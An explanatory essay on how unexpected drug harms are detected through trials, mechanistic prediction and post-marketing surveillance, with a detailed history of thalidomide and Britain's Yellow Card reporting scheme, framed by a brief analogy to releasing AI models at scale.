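# How Unexpected Drug Harms Come to Light: Surveillance, Trials and Mechanism, and What They Suggest for Monitoring AI

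## Three ways an unexpected drug harm can be found

An adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended effect that a drug causes at normal doses. Companies test for such effects before they sell a drug, but some serious ones are found only afterwards, when far more people, and different kinds of people, have taken it. The wider term *adverse event*, as *Role of Pharmacogenetics in Adverse Drug Reactions* explains, covers any medical problem that arises while someone is using a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Much of drug safety work is deciding which adverse events are adverse reactions.

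The harms of three drugs were discovered in different ways. Thalidomide, a sedative that reached patients in 1957, caused birth defects that doctors noticed in newborns. Fen-phen, a pair of appetite suppressants, caused heart valve damage that clinicians saw in their patients. Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attack. Researchers had predicted this risk from the drug's biological effects, and trials later showed it. Developers of AI models face a similar problem because they also test a product on a small scale and then release it to a very large public.

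### How a drug reaches the market

Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) describes how a mass poisoning ended this. In 1937 the Massengill company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol after checking its taste, colour and labelling but not its toxicity. At least 107 people died. Congress then gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, the power to demand evidence of safety. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress added a procedure for authorising human trials and a requirement that companies show a drug works.

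Testing now starts in the laboratory and in animals. A company must send the FDA its animal and toxicity results before it gives the drug to a person, and the agency has 30 days to review the application. Trials in people follow in three phases, which the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, sets out:

- Phase 1 takes several months and usually enrols 20 to 100 people, most often healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose, starting from the animal data, to learn how much the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on.
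- Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients for up to two years, to look for benefit and side effects. About a third go on.
- Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. Between 25% and 30% go on.

Multiplied together, those rates mean that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering human trials pass all three phases. Some companies run further trials, known as phase 4, after approval.

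The number of large trials a drug needs is now in dispute. The same FDA guide calls for two, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one. In February 2026, two FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would by default accept a single good trial with confirmatory evidence, which can include an account of how the drug works. They argued that biologists now understand drugs well enough for a second trial to add less than it once did. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, a July 2026 report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, suggests that the policy may not last. Prasad and Makary's argument also applies mainly to whether a drug works. Knowing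 how a drug produces its benefit does not reveal its other effects, and skipping a second trial leaves fewer patients in the safety data.

### Trials, predictions and surveillance

A harm that nobody intended can surface by any of three routes.

One way is a trial, in which investigators give the drug to one group and something else to another, then compare how often each group falls ill. They need the comparison because the harm may also occur in people who do not take the drug, at what is called the background rate. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a testing standard shared by European, American and Japanese regulators, points out that only some trial designs reveal this rate. A placebo group shows it directly. A group on another active drug shows only how the two drugs differ, so more illness in one group could mean that its drug is harmful or that the other drug is protective. Without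 a comparison group, investigators have trouble attributing an illness to the drug.

Researchers can also predict a harm before anyone has seen it in patients, based on the drug's known mechanism, the chain of biological steps by which it produces an effect. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), its guidance to companies on safety testing, recommends targeted tests for any problem suspected from laboratory data or related drugs. A prediction can therefore lead investigators to measure something in a trial that they would otherwise have left out.

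The third way is post-marketing surveillance, which includes every method of looking for harms once a drug is on sale. A doctor, patient or company may send a regulator or journal a spontaneous report, which describes a suspected reaction and isn't prompted by a study. In active surveillance, investigators search health records or insurance data without waiting for reports. Either method can produce a signal, which is evidence strong enough to investigate but not yet proof.

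Surveillance has the longest list of discoveries. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, judges that national reporting systems, together with the medical literature, have been the most effective means of recognising new reactions since the 1960s. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how 18 important reactions came to light and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report, a doctor's account of one or a few cases. This record probably overstates the role of surveillance somewhat, because a harm that is predicted or found in a trial early enough can keep a drug off the market, and so never appear in a list of harms found in marketed drugs.

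### The rule of three

Trials miss rare harms for a reason that is purely arithmetical. Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set the chance of that record at 5%:

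(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of *n* patients suffers the harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and shows that even for 20 patients it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. Eypasch, a surgeon, was writing for colleagues who reported no deaths from keyhole operations and concluded that the operations were safe. He applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit for the true risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending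 on the series.

If 3,000 patients take the drug in a trial at the top of the phase 3 range and none suffers a particular serious harm, the upper limit on that harm's frequency is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The trial cannot rule out a harm of about that frequency, which would affect about 1,000 people if a million took the drug. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in the trial at all.

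| True rate of the harm | Chance that 3,000 patients include at least one case | Cases if a million people take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 63% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |

Even these figures overstate what a trial can detect. If half of the 3,000 patients take a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the limit doubles to 1 in 500. One case in a trial is also not enough to identify a reaction, because a single illness among thousands of people can easily look like a coincidence.

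Regulators do not expect trials to detect rare harms. The ICH standard for drugs taken long-term for conditions that do not threaten life recommends testing in about 1,500 people in total, and states that this is not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. Many drugs are approved after testing in fewer than 1,500 people. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median for ordinary medicines was 1,787, which by the rule of three is too few to rule out harms rarer than about 1 in 600. For orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, the median was 333, too few to rule out harms rarer than about 1 in 110.

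The median number of patients studied before approval, across all the medicines, fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017. A growing share of orphan and other narrowly targeted drugs is a likelier explanation than a decline among ordinary medicines, because an earlier count, *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, put the median for ordinary medicines at 1,708 for 2000 to 2010, slightly below the later figure for that group. Either way, companies now bring more drugs to market with limited safety data. Regulators are evidently aware of this, since 82% of the 498 medicines came with plans for extra safety monitoring after approval.

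### What trials miss besides rare harms

Some harms are common enough for a trial to catch but take too long to appear. The ICH standard is 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and only 100 treated for a year, on the grounds that most reactions first appear within a few months. If none of those 100 patients has a serious reaction, the rule of three lets us be reasonably confident only that the one-year risk is no higher than 3%. The result doesn't cover the second year, though people may take a drug for a chronic condition for decades. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that the one-year norm was met by 73% of ordinary medicines for chronic use and 7% of orphan medicines.

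Other harms fall on people whom the trials left out. According to the FDA's guidance, investigators sometimes exclude the very old, patients with other diseases and patients on other medicines. Pregnant women are sometimes excluded too, and a drug that is harmless to the mother can harm her unborn child. If a trial includes no one from a group, *n* is zero and the rule of three sets no limit on how common a harm could be in that group.

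The hardest harm to detect may be a modest increase in a disease that is already common. The FDA says a few well-documented cases of severe liver injury or aplastic anaemia (bone marrow failure) count as a signal even without a comparison group, because these conditions very rarely arise on their own. It contrasts them with sudden death among people with heart disease, some of whom would have died anyway, so only a comparison group can reveal an excess.

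Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.5%. A one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo would expect about 22 heart attacks against 15, a difference that chance alone often produces. The trial would have less than a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result, and would need about 7,700 patients in each group to raise that chance to 80%. The drug would nevertheless harm 1 patient in 200 every year, or 5,000 in every million. That is five times the limit given by the rule of three for a 3,000-patient trial, but the rule doesn't apply here because it requires a background rate close to zero.

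Doctors are no better than trials at detecting a drug harm when it is a common illness. A doctor who sees a heart attack in a man of 65 has no particular reason to suspect his painkiller, but would have reason to ask what caused a very rare condition in a young patient.

### Type A and type B reactions

How much prediction can help depends on what causes the reaction. In 1977 Rawlins and Thompson divided adverse drug reactions into two types, and pharmacologists still use this division, though others have since added more types. Type A reactions follow from the drug's known effects. They depend on the dose and tend to be common. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, gives the example of bleeding in patients on anticoagulants, which happens when the drug suppresses clotting too much. Type B reactions are unrelated to the drug's normal action. For example, penicillin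 causes anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, in a few people, and this reaction is unrelated to how penicillin kills bacteria.

In principle a pharmacologist can foresee a type A reaction, and a trial can confirm it by comparing doses. Finding type B reactions mostly depends on surveillance, since they are often too rare for a trial to detect and nobody has a reason to look for them.

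But the line between the two types shifts as researchers learn more. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* (2026) points out that some type B reactions may be off-target effects, which occur when a drug acts on a molecule other than its intended target. Once researchers know which other molecules a drug acts on, a reaction that looked bizarre can become predictable.

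People can sometimes predict a harm without knowing its mechanism. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, discusses phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant linked to liver damage in two patients in 1963. He classed the reaction as type B. He still found the report convincing at once, without any explanation of how the drug injured the liver, because five chemically related drugs already had a record of liver damage.

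### Suspicion, proof, mechanism and action

Accounts of a drug disaster often give a single date on which someone "discovered" the harm. That date can refer to any of four events:

- **First suspicion:** someone proposes that the drug may be causing the harm.
- **Proof of cause:** evidence rules out coincidence well enough to persuade most experts. It may come from a randomised trial, from a controlled study of patients' histories, or from rechallenge, which means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns.
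- **Explanation of mechanism:** researchers work out the biological steps from drug to injury.
- **Regulatory action:** a regulator or the company adds a warning, restricts the drug or withdraws it.

Evidence from these three sources can arrive many years apart. In 1963 *The Lancet* published a report linking the contraceptive pill Conovid to coronary thrombosis, a clot in an artery of the heart. According to Venning, other researchers verified the link seven years later, but experts did not generally accept it until controlled studies confirmed it 13 years after the first report. He classed this reaction as type A, the supposedly predictable kind. Another 1963 report had described part of a plausible mechanism, changes in blood clotting among women on the pill. But some women have heart attacks without taking the pill, and neither the first report nor the clotting data could show that women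 on the pill were having more of them.

The four events need not come in that order either, and some may never happen. Phenoxypropazine was withdrawn because of suspicion and its resemblance to related drugs, and further proof then became impossible because nobody was taking it. A regulator may also keep a drug with a proven harm on sale, with a warning, if its benefits are large enough. For thalidomide, fen-phen and Vioxx, the question of how the harm was found has four answers, one for each event, and a fair comparison of the cases has to cover all four.

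## Thalidomide: birth defects noticed by doctors, 1957 to 1962

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, launched thalidomide as a sedative in late 1957 under the name Contergan. It advertised the drug as harmless and took 40% of the German sedative market, according to McCredie's *The thalidomide story*. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for insomnia and morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962. The best-known defect is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so hands or feet grow close to the trunk. Thalidomide also damaged ears, eyes, hearts and bowels.

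### Tests before sale

Grünenthal claimed that thalidomide was safe largely because high doses did not kill mice. *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) describes the tests, which the company's researchers published in 1956. Mice survived oral doses above 5,000 mg per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 mg of phenobarbitone, a standard sedative, killed half the mice given it. This looked like an advantage at a time when people used sleeping pills to kill themselves. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate 30 days of treatment. A clinical report on 300 patients had no placebo group and did not state how long the patients took the drug.

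The researchers never measured how much thalidomide reached the animals' blood. The drug barely dissolves in water, so the mice may have survived because they absorbed very little. George Somers raised this possibility in print in 1960. He was chief pharmacologist at the Distillers Company, which sold the drug in Britain and the Commonwealth. He later found that a finely ground form in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. Grünenthal had just begun selling such a preparation for children.

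Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. The suppliers later argued that companies did not normally run such tests in the 1950s, but Botting cites a counterexample, meprobamate, a sedative first described in 1954. Its developer fed it to rats for 12 weeks, mated them and examined the young.

### Nerve damage in adults

The first serious adverse reaction to emerge was nerve damage, not birth defects. In October 1959 a German neurologist named Voss asked Grünenthal whether Contergan could damage nerves, because three of his patients had developed nerve inflammation after taking it for a year. The company replied that it knew of no such effect, although doctors and pharmacists had been telling its representatives about tingling, giddiness and cold hands and feet since April. Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote up 20 cases. Grünenthal's staff tried to talk him out of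 publishing, and his paper did not appear until May 1961.

A Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, published the first report, in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. He described four long-term users with tingling feet and hands, cold extremities, unsteadiness and night cramps. Coca and colleagues write that the patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years and that their symptoms subsided when they stopped. Botting instead gives 18 months to two years and writes that the symptoms eased but did not go away. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to thalidomide, and Grünenthal had to accept prescription-only sale in Germany.

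These spontaneous reports were about nerve damage, but they also helped people discover the birth defects. News of the nerve damage helped prompt an obstetrician in Sydney, the father of an affected child in Germany and a drug reviewer in Washington to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus.

### The German epidemic

German doctors noticed unusual birth defects long before they knew the cause. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a baby with phocomelia of the arms and legs. He could find no similar case in the German literature, or in records that a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913. In September 1960 two paediatricians, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, presented the cases of two severely malformed babies born on consecutive days in the same small town. A year later Wiedemann published 13 cases he had seen in ten months, compared with four in the whole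 of the 1950s. The rate was about 40 times higher. He ruled out infection, radiation, contraceptive chemicals and attempted abortion. He was convinced that a newly introduced poison was responsible, but he could not identify it.

Another paediatrician, Weicker, came close to identifying the cause. By August 1961 he had detailed histories of 20 affected children, and five of them mentioned Contergan. He dismissed the drug because he believed that Americans used it widely and had no such epidemic. This reasoning was sensible, but the drug was not on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application, recalls in a memoir held by the FDA that a letter from Grünenthal would have given him the wrong idea. Weicker had also written to American hospitals, and only one centre, in Cincinnati, reported similar births. He discounted those cases because there were so few.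 Merrell, the company seeking to sell thalidomide in America, was based in Cincinnati, and one of the doctors testing the drug for Merrell had delivered malformed babies.

Parents' memories were a further obstacle. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked one affected family about medicines and received a list of ten drugs that did not include Contergan. Only about one mother in five named it in his first questionnaires. Few people would think to mention a tablet or two of a supposedly harmless sedative taken many months earlier. Some mothers had unknowingly taken thalidomide in combination products that were not labelled as containing it.

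### Sydney, June 1961

In Australia, a doctor linked birth defects to thalidomide five weeks after the first case recognised there. EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a history by Jennifer Vanderbes, describes how William McBride, an obstetrician at Crown Street Women's Hospital, delivered three babies with similar malformations on 4 May, 24 May and 8 June 1961. All three died. McBride checked the mothers' records and found that he had given each of them Distaval, the Distillers brand of thalidomide. He had written to the company on 9 May to praise the drug.

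McBride then looked for a reason the drug might do this. The company's bulletin described thalidomide as a derivative of glutamic acid, and aminopterin, a cancer drug that doctors knew could cause abortion, was one too. He also remembered Florence's letter and noticed that the bulletin listed no tests in pregnancy. The comparison with aminopterin led him to the right drug, but it did not correctly explain how thalidomide causes birth defects. Researchers did not identify the protein that thalidomide binds in the embryo until 2010.

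Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Some hold that Pat Sparrow, a midwife and the labour ward's night supervisor, suspected the drug before McBride did. In Vanderbes's version, the ward nurses had noticed since the start of the year that many women were miscarrying malformed fetuses and that all of them were McBride's patients. They told Sparrow, who alerted him. The hospital's medical superintendent, John Newlinds, had separately found that its malformation rate was three times the national average. He was mapping the mothers' addresses, partly because he was worried about a nuclear reactor south of the city. In this version, the nurses recognised the outbreak and McBride identified the drug. The nurses were better placed to notice the pattern because they saw every obstetrician's patients.

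Newlinds removed Distaval from the hospital pharmacy that June, based on three births and without waiting for animal experiments. Almost nothing happened outside the hospital. The Distillers sales manager in Sydney found the theory preposterous, and a professor of pharmacology turned down McBride's request for animal tests. According to Botting, Distillers in London did not receive McBride's warning until 21 November.

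McBride's published report, McBride (1961), *Thalidomide and congenital abnormalities*, is a three-paragraph letter in *The Lancet* of 16 December. In it, McBride reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies exposed to the drug, compared with a background rate of about 1.5% for congenital abnormalities in general. The 1.5% figure comes from Botting's account of the letter. The transcription in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) has 15%, which must be missing a decimal point, because it would mean that about one baby in seven is born with an abnormality and would put the background rate close to the rate in exposed babies.

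He gave no counts, so the 20% could have come from 15 women or 150. Caution about his unsupported numbers is sensible because he later falsified data to try to show that another drug, Debendox, caused birth defects. But the case against thalidomide did not depend on him, because Lenz had independently reached the same conclusion.

### Lenz and the withdrawals

Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes how Lenz visited the parents of a girl born without arms on 11 November 1961, and the mother mentioned Contergan. The next day, another father told him that he suspected the drug because he had read that it could damage nerves. After these conversations, Lenz asked other families specifically about Contergan.

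He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and followed up with a letter. He could not yet prove the link, but he argued that the company should not sell the drug until someone had shown it was safe. That weekend he told a conference of paediatricians that a substance, which he did not name, might be causing the epidemic. Grünenthal's representatives warned him of legal consequences if his accusations were false. At a meeting with health officials on 24 November, they offered only a label advising against use in pregnancy, which the officials decided was not enough. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* ran the story on Sunday 26 November. MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn* gives 27 November as the date Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

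Distillers withdrew thalidomide in Britain around the start of December. McCredie counts McBride's *Lancet* letter among the reports that forced the companies to act, but it was published about two weeks after the withdrawal, so only McBride's private warning could have contributed.

### Why a few doctors could see it

The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, writing for the James Lind Library in 2003, puts the discovery down to how striking and how rare the defect was. Simple arithmetic shows how much the rarity mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that phocomelia normally occurs in 1 birth in 50,000. A hospital with 2,000 births then expects 2,000/50,000 = 0.04 cases. If cases arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing three or more is

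1 − e^(−0.04) × (1 + 0.04 + 0.04²/2) ≈ 0.00001

or about once in 100,000 times. McBride's hospital had about 4,000 births a year, so it would have had roughly 400 in the five weeks that separated his first case from his third. On the same assumption, the chance of three cases among 400 births is about 1 in 12 million.

If thalidomide had instead caused three extra cases of some ordinary malformation, nobody would have noticed. If 1.5% of babies have a malformation of some kind, the hospital with 2,000 births would average 30 cases, and would have 33 or more by chance about one time in three.

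These odds somewhat overstate the evidence from a single cluster, because any of many hospitals might have noticed one. Among 10,000 hospitals of that size, the chance that at least one would see three cases by luck is about one in ten. By late 1961, though, the excess was visible across whole cities. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns had the new pattern of defects, which is 85 times the rate assumed here. Other malformations had not become more common.

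A cluster of birth defects shows that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. The German paediatricians had good evidence of an outbreak for months before anyone there acted on a suspicion that Contergan was the cause. McBride was quicker partly because he had prescribed the drug himself and could check his own records.

### From suspicion to proof

Once Lenz knew to ask about thalidomide, many more mothers said they had taken it. McCredie reports that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken the drug in early pregnancy. Even if half of all pregnant women in Germany had been taking it, a result that extreme would have had a chance of only about 1 in 45 million. Biased recall was a more serious concern than coincidence, because a mother who hears that a drug may be to blame is more likely to remember taking it. To address this, Lenz and his colleagues looked for prescriptions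 and hospital records.

Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading expert on the causes of birth defects, still had doubts in April 1962 because some women had taken the drug and had normal babies, while some mothers of affected children denied having taken it. Many of those mothers had taken it unknowingly in combination products. The women with normal babies had taken it at a time in pregnancy when it did not cause these defects. In 1965 Edelgard Nowack searched 945 case records and selected 82 in which the mother's use of the drug was well documented and precisely dated. Her paper, which Newman (2014) includes in *English translations of 3 early German papers*, shows that the drug harmed the ears and limbs only if the mother took it between about day 34 and day 50 after her last period. Within that period the damage followed the order in which organs form, from missing ears when the drug was taken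 on the earliest days to three-jointed thumbs when it was taken on the last.

The location of the cases also suggested that a product was causing them. West Germany had thousands of cases, while East Germany, where the drug was not sold, had none. Canada had more than 150 cases, and the United States had very few.

The end of the epidemic after the withdrawal convinced Warkany. A pregnancy lasts about 280 days from the last period, so the last babies exposed during the sensitive period, days 34 to 50, should have been born 230 to 246 days later, or about eight months. McCredie writes that the epidemic did stop eight months after the withdrawals. The withdrawals were a kind of rechallenge in reverse, carried out on a whole population. The strongest proof therefore came only after the regulators and companies had acted.

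### Frances Kelsey and the American application

The best argument that theory could have prevented the disaster comes from the United States, where the FDA did not approve thalidomide. In 1962 Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* credited scientific foresight. Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, had studied antimalarial drugs during the war, which led her to suspect that a minor nerve effect in adults might mean more serious harm to the unborn. Her memoir supports part of that account but gives more weight to missing data.

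Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the drug as Kevadon. The FDA had 60 days to object, after which approval was automatic. Kelsey was in her second month at the agency, and her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy. She first objected to the quality of the evidence. Merrell had sent about 30 doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA's chemist also found problems, including mistranslated German, and its pharmacologist asked how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey's husband Ellis, also a pharmacologist, read part of a later submission and judged its absorption data meaningless. *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (Essinger and Koutzenko, 2019) quotes his December 1960 memo. None of them yet had evidence of a specific danger.

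Kelsey read Florence's letter in late January or early February 1961. She asked Merrell for more evidence of safety, and in a letter that May she complained that the company had known about the nerve damage without openly disclosing it. (Her memoir dates the May letter to the 25th, but UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* gives the 5th.) The nerve damage also led her to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if three or four months of use could injure an adult, a fetus exposed for up to nine months might also be harmed.

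Her knowledge of fetal pharmacology made the question more pressing. She had learned from wartime experiments that quinine crosses the placenta in rabbits and that rabbit fetuses, unlike adults, cannot break it down. By 1960 her FDA colleagues were worried about several similar problems. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not clear it, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some girls in the womb. These were reasons for caution about any drug in pregnancy, and Kelsey admits that she does not know exactly where her concern about thalidomide in particular began.

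In a memo of 26 September 1961, two months before the news from Germany, Kelsey recorded telling Merrell that she was worried about a possible effect on the fetus and about the lack of findings on the nerve damage. She did not foresee missing limbs, and she recalls that the nerve damage worried the FDA more than the possible risk in pregnancy did. She describes the agency's objections as theoretical, "largely based on the fact that there was no evidence that it was safe."

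Merrell's only study in pregnancy covered the last months, after the baby's limbs have formed, so it could not rule out even a large risk in early pregnancy. The study was also dubious. Scientific American reports that Ray Nulsen, the obstetrician named as its author, later testified that Merrell's director of clinical research had written the paper.

Kelsey's theory led her to the right question, and the drug stayed off the market because Merrell could not answer it. The FDA never formally rejected thalidomide, but kept finding the application incomplete until Merrell withdrew it in March 1962. Merrell had already agreed to a label warning that nobody knew the drug's effects in pregnancy, and the FDA had accepted such disclaimers for other drugs. If the company had satisfied Kelsey about the nerve damage by the summer of 1961, thalidomide might well have gone on sale with that warning.

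The delay did not protect everyone. The law allowed Merrell to distribute the drug for testing without the FDA's permission, and the company supplied more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to an estimated 20,000 patients. The FDA later traced about 17 affected children in the United States. About half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

### Would better testing have caught it?

Somers began giving thalidomide to pregnant animals when he heard of Lenz's and McBride's suspicions. In April 1962, five months after the withdrawals, he reported that rabbits had produced young with shortened forelegs and deformed hind legs. His dose of 150 mg per kilogram was far higher than a human dose, but the peak level of the drug in the rabbits' blood was only about three times the level in patients. He later got the same result with 30 mg.

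Other animals gave less clear results. Some rats had malformed young, but more often the embryos died and the mother's body reabsorbed them, so the only visible sign was a small litter. Several laboratories found no effect on the fetus. Botting suggests some reasons for this. Laboratory animals often give birth at night and eat deformed young before anyone sees them. Small skeletal defects are hard to find without staining the bones. Thalidomide also breaks down quickly in alkaline solution, so some researchers were probably dosing their animals with inactive products. This happened in one rabbit study that found no harm, as its author later accepted. Monkeys, however, were very sensitive to the drug. In an experiment cited in UNSW Embryology's *Abnormal Development*, three days of dosing in early pregnancy led to limb defects in seven of eight fetuses.

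In July 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver, who was campaigning for stricter drug laws, said that tests on rabbits or guinea pigs would have exposed the danger, according to the newspaper report *Kefauver Alleges Inadequate Tests Of Thalidomide*. Botting has no doubt that the procedures Britain adopted in the early 1960s would have exposed it. Those procedures called for researchers to test drugs in rabbits as well as in rats or mice, and to open the uterus just before birth and count both dead and live embryos. Botting is writing against opponents of animal experiments, but Somers's quick success with rabbits supports his claim.

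Even a conscientious company might not have run the right test in 1957. The precedent was meprobamate, whose developer tested it on rats and examined the young after birth. The same test on thalidomide might have shown nothing worse than small litters, especially if the rats absorbed little of the drug. Grünenthal could then have advertised its product as tested in pregnancy. Tests on pregnant rabbits would very probably have revealed the harm, but nobody at the time had a particular reason to prefer rabbits to rats.

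Kelsey distrusted animal tests as proof of safety. In speeches quoted in Waggoner and Lyerly's *Clinical Trials in Pregnancy and the "Shadows of Thalidomide"*, she argued that a well-controlled study of comparatively few women in early pregnancy should have been enough to reveal the danger. If the drug harmed one exposed baby in five, as McBride's figure implies, a study of 30 women taking it during the sensitive period would have had a 99% chance of producing at least two affected babies. Researchers would have learned of the danger from an average of six affected babies instead of more than 10,000.

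Regulators responded to thalidomide by requiring reproductive tests in animals and setting up systems to collect doctors' reports of suspected harm. But in 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep all women who could become pregnant out of early trials. Waggoner and Lyerly find that most new drugs still reach the market with no data from human pregnancies.

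## Reporting systems and the reliability of first reports, 1962 to the 1990s

Thalidomide showed that companies tested drugs too little before sale and that nobody had an organised way to notice harm afterwards. The US Congress addressed the first problem with the 1962 law on drug trials and proof of benefit, which it passed unanimously on 10 October, according to Coca and colleagues. Even large trials usually miss rare reactions, so governments also began to collect spontaneous reports. Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse reactions and the community*, writes that before thalidomide nobody anywhere had tried to monitor new medicines systematically.

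### Britain's yellow cards

In early 1963 a British company could still sell a drug without satisfying any independent body that it was safe. According to an official review, *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (TSO, 2004), ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs that June. On 4 May 1964 its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country, asking for prompt reports of "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment". Doctors reported on reply-paid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name. Within a year the committee was receiving up to 100 cards a week.

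Dunlop's terms made it easy to report early. Doctors did not have to show that the drug had caused the harm. The committee promised confidentiality, and ministers promised never to use the reports to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions. Lenz had faced legal threats for voicing a suspicion about thalidomide that he could not yet prove, but a British doctor could now report such a suspicion privately.

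At first the Yellow Card scheme took reports only from doctors and dentists. It began accepting them from coroners in 1969 and from hospital pharmacists in 1997. In 1983 a working party advised the regulator to keep refusing reports from patients, who could not report until 2005, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a press release from the MHRA, the current UK regulator. These rules would have excluded reports from the Sydney midwife who may have suspected thalidomide before McBride did, and from the German father who told Lenz he suspected it.

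Some doctors have argued that Britain could have had such a system much earlier. In 1893 *The Lancet* published a survey of deaths under chloroform and other anaesthetics, which one later writer called a forerunner of spontaneous reporting. Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, examined this and two other supposed missed chances, and concluded that acting on all three would probably not have prevented the thalidomide disaster entirely. The German epidemic supports this conclusion, because a reporting system collects suspicions about drugs, and the German paediatricians who saw the malformed babies did not suspect a drug for two years.

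Other countries set up similar systems, and the World Health Organization (WHO) began to pool their reports. Pooling helps detect very rare reactions. If a reaction affects 1 user in 100,000, and 50,000 people take the drug in each of ten countries, each country can expect half a case, but together they can expect five. Coca and colleagues date the WHO programme to 1963, with centres in ten countries, but according to TSO, Britain joined a pilot study in 1967. The 1963 date may refer to the decision to create a programme.

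### The path of one report

*The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Crooks, 1977) describes how Britain handled doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions in the mid-1970s. A doctor whose patient developed jaundice while taking a new painkiller, for example, would fill in a card and post it. Medically qualified staff reviewed new cards twice a week, and clerks coded the drug and the reaction for a computer. If the case looked important, a part-time field worker, also a doctor, might contact the sender for more details. The office acknowledged every card and sent back what it knew about the drug or the reaction.

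A single case of jaundice is weak evidence against a drug, because jaundice has many other causes. If more cards arrived, researchers might begin a study, or the regulator's advisers might ask the manufacturer to write to doctors or change its product information. In the most serious cases, the government could take the drug off the market. Reports of jaundice led companies to voluntarily withdraw two drugs, the painkiller ibufenac and the heart drug benziodarone.

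Most signals led to something milder than a ban or withdrawal. UK Parliament's *Drugs yellow cards*, a written answer from 1983, lists 18 warning leaflets sent to doctors since 1964, or about one a year. TSO lists 11 major safety problems that yellow cards helped to identify between 1995 and 1999. Nine of them led to warnings, restrictions or new instructions for use. Of the other two, one led to a ban on a Chinese herbal ingredient, *Aristolochia*, and one to the withdrawal of the antipsychotic sertindole after reports of sudden cardiac death. Sertindole returned in 2002 with stronger warnings.

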